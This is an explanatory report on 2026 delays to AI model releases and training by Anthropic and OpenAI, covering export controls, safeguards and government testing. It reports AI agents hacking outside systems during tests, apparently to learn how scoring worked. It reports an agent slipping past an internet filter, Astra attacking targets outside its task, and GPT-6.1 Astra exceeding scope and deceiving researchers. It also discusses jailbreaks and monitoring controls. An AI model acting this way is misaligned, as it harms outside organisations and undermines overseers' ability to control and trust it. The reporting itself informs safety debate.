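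An export control was a strange response to a jailbreak, because American criminals could use the jailbreak just as well. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, it could have complied while leaving Fable 5 open to every US user, without fixing the flaw. The order also covered Mythos 5, a model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had deliberately given to vetted partners, and a way around Fable 5's filters doesn't explain why those partners had to lose access. The government may have had a separate worry about foreign access to the stronger model, but Anthropic did not mention one in its posts.

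### What had changed by 30 June

Anthropic trained a new classifier to target the behaviour in Amazon's report, and says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. That figure does not measure how well the classifier blocks other techniques. Anthropic also admits that the new classifier blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, but does not say how many more.

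When the classifier blocks a request, the system passes it to Opus 4.8. By Anthropic's account, Opus 4.8 can find the same flaws that Fable 5 found for Amazon, so a user who tries the technique today may get a similar answer from the older model, unless its own safeguards stop it. If the behaviour was dangerous, as the government held, the repair is incomplete. Anthropic held that it was harmless, in which case no repair was needed. The blogger thezvi argues in *GPT-5.6* that the only real fix is a classifier clever enough to allow the defensive request, because then there is nothing to bypass. Anthropic instead blocked more requests.

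The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the safeguards from before and after the change. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That makes the suspension harder to explain, since the safeguards that prompted it got the same praise as their replacements. Anthropic gave no figures from CAISI's tests. Techopedia wrote that CAISI had verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic did not claim this. Officials at CAISI and the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce office that handles export licences, know what the tests found, and some of Anthropic's staff presumably do too.

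Lutnick ended the licence requirement in a letter on 30 June. He wrote that the bureau had evaluated the "diversion risks now presented" by the two models. Diversion is the trade term for goods reaching people who aren't supposed to have them. Ghaffary and Eastland, who saw the letter, report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that Anthropic had pledged to deter and address security risks and to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models.

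Anthropic published its own list of commitments. It will give the government early access to models that substantially advance abilities relevant to national security, and to their safeguards, and will lend staff to help test them. It will also report significant jailbreaks, send its replacement safeguards for independent tests, and provide computing power for government research. It later published a fuller version of the severity scale and opened a programme for researchers to report jailbreaks.

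Anthropic could have trained the classifier while Fable 5 was still running. It seems less likely to have made the commitments without the suspension, although it had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years. The commitments are the most lasting result of the 18 days, and they apply more to future models than to the fault that Amazon found.

### GPT-5.6 goes to about 20 organisations

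On 26 June, with Fable 5 still offline, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 in three versions: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had shown the government its plans beforehand and that officials had asked it to release the model first to a small group of trusted partners. Techopedia reports that Lutnick had phoned Sam Altman with a warning.

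OpenAI wrote that it had told the government about the partners' participation, but Ghaffary and Eastland report that Altman said the administration had approved them. Approval, unlike notification, gives officials a veto over a company's customers. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that there were around 20 partners and that OpenAI did not disclose their names or what kinds of organisation they were.

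OpenAI's help page *A preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna* said there was no application form or waiting list for the preview for organisations without an account representative. OpenAI's existing Trusted Access for Cyber programme verifies the identity of people doing security work and gives them extra access, but membership did not get anyone into the preview.

OpenAI said it was cautious because Sol was a large step up in ability and benchmarks could not capture every way of using it. On ExploitBench, Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview while producing about a third as much text. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, it found bugs and parts of exploits but never assembled a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI therefore rated it High for cybersecurity, below the top level, Critical.

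OpenAI also wanted to use the preview to find out whether its safeguards interfered with legitimate work, especially security work that looks like an attack. The twenty or so organisations in the preview, chosen partly to satisfy the government, were a small sample for this. Trusted Access members would have been a better sample because they do this kind of work every day.

### What the 13 days produced

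OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 9 July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026), citing one unnamed source, reports that CAISI had done additional testing and that OpenAI had sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. It gives no test results. Nextgov's *OpenAI’s advanced GPT-5.6 models to be publicly released* (2026) could not establish whether OpenAI had changed the models before the wider release, because the company did not answer.

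OpenAI published the *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) at the start of the interval and replaced it with the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) at the end. Their opening sections are nearly identical. Both report that automated searches for universal jailbreaks used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on one A100 graphics chip. The two cards also give the same scores for resisting malicious instructions hidden in other software's output and for answering medical questions. OpenAI had evidently done most of the work by 26 June.

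The main addition is a passage on caution, in which OpenAI wrote in July that Sol's cyber safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of previous models, and that users could easily retry blocked requests on a weaker model. The comparison is with older models, so it does not show that OpenAI tightened the safeguards during the preview. The ratio is also hard to judge without the number of innocent requests blocked, because a filter that refused every request would block even more harmful activity.

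| Model | Stated reason for the delay | What had changed when it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | A technique for getting round its safeguards | A classifier that blocks the technique, and promises about future models |
| Mythos 5 | Covered by the same order | Access returned for about 100 US organisations, with no announced change to the model |
| GPT-5.6 | A government request, and OpenAI's uncertainty about a more capable model | More government testing, with no published account of its effect on the model |

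OpenAI could have done much of this with the model on public sale, but it could not have taken back a working exploit, just as it could not have taken back GPT-4's advice on weapons. That is a reasonable argument for a short check before release by people with classified knowledge of real attacks. Only CAISI's testers and OpenAI could know whether those testers used any such knowledge or found anything that OpenAI's own testers had missed.

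### Did the companies need permission?

Officials gave different accounts of whether the government approves model releases. On 30 June Lutnick announced that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Republic World's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*. A week later, when Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light, a White House official pointed to the executive order and replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release a model.

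The order protects companies less than that suggests. Its licensing clause provides that nothing in that section authorises a mandatory licence or clearance for releasing AI models, but agencies keep their powers under other laws. Lutnick used one of those laws, on export control, ten days after Trump signed the order. OpenAI had just seen this happen to a competitor when officials made their request, so the request was voluntary only in a limited sense. Ghaffary and Eastland report that the directive had raised legal questions about whether export controls can govern access to AI models at all. The government lifted the directive before a court had to answer them.

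OpenAI went along with the preview but wrote publicly that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, businesses and cyber defenders. It called the preview a short-term step and the surest way to get to a wide release within weeks.

Anthropic had another reason to be suspicious, because in March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had labelled it a supply-chain risk after a contract dispute, and the company was suing over the label. No public evidence connects that dispute to the export order, and Amazon's report is enough to explain the order. But an unexplained order to a company already suing the government will look like punishment even if it isn't, which is a practical reason to want published criteria.

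Other critics thought the government had protected the public too little, or unevenly. Forkast pointed out that GPT-5.6 went on general release although findings from the UK's AISI suggested that its jailbreaks might be more severe than those of Fable 5, which officials had suspended. The two are hard to compare without an agreed scale, and their circumstances differed because OpenAI had spent two weeks with government testers before its public launch. But the US government had also helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, and that did not prevent the suspension.

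### Defenders during the two delays

The suspension took Mythos 5 away from the people meant to use it for defence. Approved US organisations were without it for two weeks, and foreign ones waited longer. On 30 June, Anthropic was still working with officials to restore it to international partners, some of whom had joined Glasswing only that month. They presumably still had Mythos Preview, because Anthropic said its other models were unaffected. Attackers lost Fable 5 for the same period, but they could still use GPT-5.5 or Kimi K2.7, both of which had reproduced Amazon's result.

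The executive order contains measures that could help defenders more than either delay did, and none of them required keeping a model from the public. Trump told agencies to set up a clearinghouse within 30 days to coordinate the search for software flaws, check them and distribute patches. The deadline fell on 2 July, the day after Fable 5 came back. He also told agencies to make it easier for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities to get security tools, including the strongest models where appropriate. Glasswing had reached these organisations least.

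Any defenders among the 20 or so organisations in the GPT-5.6 preview had a 13-day head start. Members of Trusted Access for Cyber who were not in the preview got the model on 9 July, at the same time as everyone else.

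## Models held back from August 2026: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's unreleased models

In July 2026 OpenAI ran a hacking test on AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a long task by itself. During the test, agents broke into Hugging Face using stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. OpenAI had meant to keep the roughly 1,200 agents isolated from one another, but METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought their main aim was to find out how the test's scoring program worked.

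No customer had asked for the attack. Developers had delayed earlier models mainly to stop people misusing them, but delaying a release does much less to stop a model from breaking into other companies while its own developer is testing it. After July, OpenAI and Anthropic therefore paused some training and internal use as well as releases.

Other developers found similar cases. Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that Claude had broken into three organisations' systems. Meta's Muse model hacked a company after a mistake in a test setup gave it internet access. In September, after questions from the Wall Street Journal, Google disclosed that its Gemini model had got into three companies' systems in May, in one case by guessing passwords.

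| 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI says it cannot rule out that its next model, Astra, has reached its top danger level for hacking |
| 1 September | OpenAI gives Astra that rating |
| 3 September | OpenAI begins releasing GPT-6 Astra |
| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra |
| 30 November | Anthropic's chief executive describes a pause in releases and a delay in training |

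### GPT-6 Astra and the Critical rating

OpenAI wrote in August that a model reaches Critical, its top rating for cybersecurity, if it can find unknown flaws of every severity level in many well-defended real systems and write working exploits for them without human help. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

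On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra had done well enough in early tests that the company could not rule out a Critical rating. It said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. It stopped any internal work on the model if that work did not meet its strengthened controls. On 18 August it said it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

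OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* describes two of the tests. In one, Astra found unknown flaws and combined them into an attack that escaped a web browser's sandbox, which separates web pages from the rest of the computer, and ran commands on the machine. In the other, it combined flaws in a well-defended operating system to gain more control than it should have had. GPT-5.6 Sol had never assembled a complete browser exploit by itself in OpenAI's June tests, so Astra's browser attack was a large change in about two months.

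OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra two days after announcing the rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model, reported significantly stronger protections against harmful cyber actions. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI designed the added safety work to stop malicious users and to keep the model from acting without permission. The table draws on the Axios article, eWeek, and Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

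| Control | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| Stricter isolation | The model reaching outside systems |
| Encryption of checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a developer saves during training | A thief using stolen copies |
| Monitoring of the model's use of tools, such as a command line | Unauthorised acts by the model, and misuse |
| Refusal of advanced hacking requests | Misuse by ordinary customers |
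| Strongest cyber features only for selected testers | The same |

The isolation and encryption had to come before release, because a developer needs them as soon as it has a dangerous model, even if it never sells the model. OpenAI could have kept improving the refusals after release, as with any hosted model.

The first release came 27 days after the August warning. Not all of that time was delay, because OpenAI was still working on its models for part of it. OpenAI used the time mainly to work on its own controls. The warning that such a model was coming gave outside defenders some help, but four weeks is very little time for a hospital or a water company to act on it.

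In September, OpenAI presented stricter isolation as one of its main improvements. But it reported that on 20 September, 17 days after the launch, an agent in a training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI's account does not show that the agent ran on Astra.

Outside testers also found that Astra itself could go beyond its task. The UK's AISI gave an early version a simulated hacking job with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off, The Next Web reported on 28 September. In 29.2% of runs, Astra attacked targets outside the job, without being asked, by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers might have stopped some of these attacks in the released product, but the result suggests that the model OpenAI released on 3 September was more than four times as likely as its predecessor to go wrong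 in the way that had caused the trouble in July. AISI's figures came out more than three weeks after the release.

### Who got the hacking features

OpenAI divided access to Astra by customer and by feature. Organisations in the Daybreak Access programme got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and API customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

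| Who | What they could do with Astra |
|---|---|
| Paying users and API customers | Ordinary work; the model refuses advanced hacking tasks, including writing demonstration exploits |
| Daybreak Access organisations | Use the model a few days before other customers |
| A small group of testers | Advanced security work |
| Daybreak Blue members | Advanced defensive work, at a later date |

Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public for two months while its Glasswing partners used it. OpenAI instead released Astra to organisations and the public within days of each other and withheld certain features. Ordinary customers therefore waited less, but defenders outside the small group of testers got no real head start. OpenAI also warned that its safeguards might mistake legitimate activity for an attack, which would mostly affect people doing security work. Those people would also have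 the most use for Daybreak Blue, which was not yet available when Astra launched.

Outsiders may also get into restricted features through an approved account, as they could with Glasswing. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic, reports that an unauthorised group gained access to Mythos Preview on the day the company announced it.

Attackers could also use GLM-5.3, a model strong at finding flaws, whose weights Z.ai had published a few days before Astra's launch. OpenAI's limits could therefore keep from attackers only what Astra did better than GLM-5.3. Judging by the browser test, Astra's advantage was probably large, but nobody has published a direct comparison of the two at carrying out a complete attack.

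### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and expectations were high, especially for its ability to work without human help. On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had cancelled the launch. According to a summary of that report in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), the model failed to follow instructions in internal tests, acted outside the tasks researchers had given it and tried to deceive them. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites the New York Times as reporting that the model did not meet OpenAI's safety standards.

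OpenAI described the faults more mildly. It said GPT-6.1 was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users about the work it had done, as quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The two accounts could describe the same behaviour. For example, an agent asked to tidy one folder might exceed its authority by deleting files in another, then falsely report that it kept to the first. Whether the false report counts as deception depends on why the model wrote it, which is hard to establish.

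The reports agree that OpenAI's own tests found the problem before any customer had the model. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 because of the model's behaviour, whereas it had held back GPT-2 because it feared how people would use it. KTVU reports that OpenAI's researchers had voiced the concerns, so the decision also depended on staff speaking up.

The delay could not protect OpenAI from GPT-6.1, because staff had to run the model to discover what it did. Late in September, after the agent got past the internet filter, OpenAI also said it would pause other training and testing that let its most capable models use tools. That pause addressed the events of July more directly than cancelling a launch.

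### GPT-6.2 Astra replaces it

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra instead, along with a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. If OpenAI would otherwise have launched GPT-6.1 Astra in October, its customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new flagship model.

OpenAI had resumed training its most capable models only shortly before, after cutting off their internet access, according to Bloomberg. The cutoff is the best-documented safeguard from the autumn pause. Without internet access, an agent in training can't query an outside chatbot or break into Hugging Face unless it finds another way out. OpenAI had to interrupt training to make the change, though probably not for long.

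Cutting off a model's internet access limits the damage it can do in training but doesn't teach it to stay within its task. Customers buy a model like Astra to work with their files, mail and other programs, so they can't isolate it from all of those. The safety of GPT-6.2 for customers therefore depends on whether OpenAI reduced the faults it found in GPT-6.1.

InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, says OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters for dangerous requests. Monitoring may catch a model exceeding its authority. The filters screen what users ask for, but the problem with GPT-6.1 was that it did things nobody had asked it to do.

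GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, for less than a third of the cost. InfoCity and Bloomberg both compare GPT-6.2 with other models on ability and cost, but neither reports how often GPT-6.1 or GPT-6.2 went outside a task. That rate, measured as AISI measured it for GPT-6 Astra, would be the best evidence that the delay had fixed something. It is unclear whether GPT-6.2 is a corrected GPT-6.1 or a separate model.

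The replacement received higher risk ratings than the models OpenAI had sold before. GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model rated High for AI self-improvement, the category for models that could speed up AI development. OpenAI also rated both GPT-6.2 models Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. Sol costs API users a quarter of Astra's price, so OpenAI was selling a Critical model cheaply for everyday work less than three months after its first one. The safeguards now matter more than when OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1, and more people will test them.

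### Anthropic pauses releases and postpones training

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve its models more slowly and to "make wise use of the time we gain". He published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. It proposes principles for a law on advanced AI and lists what Anthropic had already done voluntarily.

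Many news reports that day described a single six-week delay. Amodei had described several separate measures.

| What Anthropic held back | For how long |
|---|---|
| General release of new frontier models, which pushed back some launches | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Full use of one frontier model by its own staff | While it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
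| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| Use of each new frontier model in research on making later models more capable | 14 days after training |

*Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei's passage on the release pause in full but treats the six-week training delay as the length of that pause. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) also describes the training delay as a pause in release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the training delay from the release pause.

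The six weeks apply to a model that doesn't exist yet. If pretraining starts in January, that model will be some way from release even if nothing else goes wrong. The release pause applies to models that Anthropic already has, and it has no end date. Only the release pause resembles the delays of GPT-2 or Mythos Preview.

Amodei said the release pause began recently because Anthropic's classifiers were not yet good enough for more capable models. Anthropic had written much the same about its safeguards in June, shortly before it released Fable 5. It released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, three weeks before the essay. The pause therefore either began after that date or did not cover those models, and customers had lost little by the end of November.

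The limit on internal use best fits what happened in July, since it restricts the people and systems through which an unreleased model could cause trouble. Amodei did not name the model or give dates.

### What the six weeks are for

Amodei said the training delay was meant to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developer and users intend. He said the delay was not a reaction to any security incident. Some people had wondered whether it was, because of rumours the preceding weekend that Anthropic had used AI to find ways of breaking encryption. Nolan reports that the company had not confirmed the rumours and that some experts thought they were exaggerated or mistaken.

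*Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) gives the fullest list of the work. Some of it was finished by 30 November, and the rest was planned or partly done.

| Work | Finished by 30 November | Still to do |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws in Anthropic's own systems | Found and fixed more than 18,000 | |
| Computing clusters that are hard to break into | Set up for the most sensitive models | Move more research into similar ones |
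| Software from outside suppliers | | Replace it with Anthropic's own, written with Claude's help |
| Training data and training tasks | | Clean them to improve alignment |
| Staff | Moved dozens to safety and security | Move more than 100 others |
| Misuse classifiers | | Bring them up to standard before general release |

The 18,000 fixes are the largest completed result that any developer has reported from this group of delays. Volunteers had patched 629 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported to them under Glasswing, whereas Anthropic and the Glasswing partners employed the people who did their repairs. The counts are not strictly comparable, since Amodei did not say how serious the 18,000 flaws were or over what period his staff found them. He said the number was typical of what AI was uncovering across the industry, which suggests that many other companies have similar unfixed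 flaws.

This work benefits outsiders mainly by making the weights of a powerful model harder to steal. A criminal group with Mythos 5's weights could run the model without the classifiers that Anthropic and the US government argued over in June. But the benefit depends on other developers protecting comparable models just as well, because thieves can target the least secure one.

Some of the work had to come before pretraining. Anthropic must clean the data before a model learns from it, as OpenAI did with DALL-E 2, and it needs secure clusters before it has weights to store. It could have fixed flaws in its internal systems during training, so the delay helps with those mainly by freeing people. Many of the people who moved to this work came from the teams that would have been building the next model.

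Anthropic continued smaller-scale research while pretraining was postponed. According to a footnote in Amodei's essay, reported by TechCrunch and carried in Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), this work would let the company make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay. The postponement of Anthropic's next model will therefore be shorter than the postponement of pretraining.

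METR researchers worked inside Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. At double speed, a six-week pause delays as much progress as a twelve-week pause would have a year earlier. People working on security still get only six weeks, although they too can use Claude.

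### Deciding when the pauses end

Anthropic will extend the training delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei did not name a test that would show enough progress, such as outside experts trying and failing to steal the model weights. The condition for resuming releases is clearer, since a company can measure how many harmful requests its classifiers block and how many harmless ones they block by mistake, but he did not give the figure Anthropic needs to reach.

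METR had encountered the same problem with OpenAI's private thresholds for gpt-oss. A developer can make a good decision using private criteria, but nobody else can tell whether it met those criteria or lowered them when a competitor released a better model.

For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research into more capable models, though alignment and security work may start as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. This wait is hard to check because Anthropic decides which research counts as safety work, and the line is often blurred. Training that makes a model follow instructions better, for example, also makes it more useful.

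Amodei called the two-week wait an experiment. He wants Congress to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Some support for the longer period comes from a GPT-4 tester, who said that certain dangerous abilities surfaced only after two months.

Both waits are meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their successors without human involvement. Amodei wrote that current models can't do this but may be able to soon. The waits would give people time to study each model before it helps make another.

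### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Tech Trenches makes the strongest practical objection, that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see pretraining begin. The company itself reported the date, the delay and the reasons, and it alone will decide when the work is good enough.

There is some evidence that the delay is real. Anthropic mentioned it on 26 October in its prospectus, the document a company must file before selling shares to the public. The company said the delay was longer than a month and listed it among the risks to its business. Tech Trenches accepts that a false statement there would carry legal risk and so believes that Anthropic did postpone something. The filing also makes it less likely that the delay was invented for the November essay, though it shows that the news was five weeks old when Amodei used it to support his proposals.

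Independent evaluators might eventually provide a better check. Johnson reports that METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have staff inside Anthropic with "employee-like access". They could confirm when pretraining starts and which projects use a new model during its first 14 days. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi thinks the companies have not fully provided the access they promised, partly because they want to protect their trade secrets. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative about the speed of Anthropic's research.

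Others suspected marketing. Anthropic's shares were up about 7% at the open on 30 November and 15.9% at the close, according to Nolan and WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches points out that a major share index was adding the company that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the essay can't explain the whole rise. Still, the rise suggests that the delay did not much worry investors. Amodei maintained that Anthropic had repeatedly given up revenue and part of its commercial lead for safety. In October he had cited Mythos, which he said the company held back from February to June, probably losing much of a lead of several months.

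A second group of critics thought the proposed law would help the largest companies. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video company Argil, calling the plan "Skynet with a press office". He argued that only companies with large legal teams could afford to comply, and that Amodei had not explained how to keep the regulator itself trustworthy. Amodei's proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier, so it would exempt most small developers, but a young company trying to reach the frontier and compete with Anthropic would face the same tests and waiting periods with far less money.

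Anthropic had also been promoting a weaker bill in Washington. Politico reported in October that the company's draft would let only the Commerce Department ask a court to halt a model, and only if there were an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state AI laws. After criticism, an Anthropic policy official said the company would change that provision, and Amodei now says federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed. He also wants regulators to be able to block the training or deployment of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. These are substantial concessions, but he made them in an essay, and Tech Trenches notes that the proposed speed limit has no bill text yet.

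Safety campaigners objected that Anthropic was doing too little. More than 100 protesters gathered outside its headquarters on the day its shares began trading, and a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said Anthropic was not a safe AI company. thezvi welcomed many of the proposals but found no explanation for Amodei's confidence that companies could build AI safely. He also worried that audits and tests could not stop a determined company.

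Google meanwhile kept releasing models, with four in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. It said the last of them, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked first on one index of coding agents. In September, a Google manager had said that the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement. Anthropic's pause protects customers from its own model, but not from an equally capable one that a competitor might offer with weaker safeguards.

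Amodei expects the example to put pressure on others, and he has some evidence for that. OpenAI matched his September promise to let evaluators work inside the company. On the day of his November essay, OpenAI published a statement asking every leading developer to promise never to build superintelligence if that would mean losing control of it. But the statement included no date or way of enforcing the promise, and OpenAI had released two models rated Critical less than two weeks earlier.

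Anthropic's CEO rejects a complete halt because he thinks authoritarian states would then build the most powerful AI first. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), he calls six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He estimates that those companies are also rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China's, so a company can't delay for long on its own without losing much of its lead. He wants a law because, in a passage thezvi quotes, "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".
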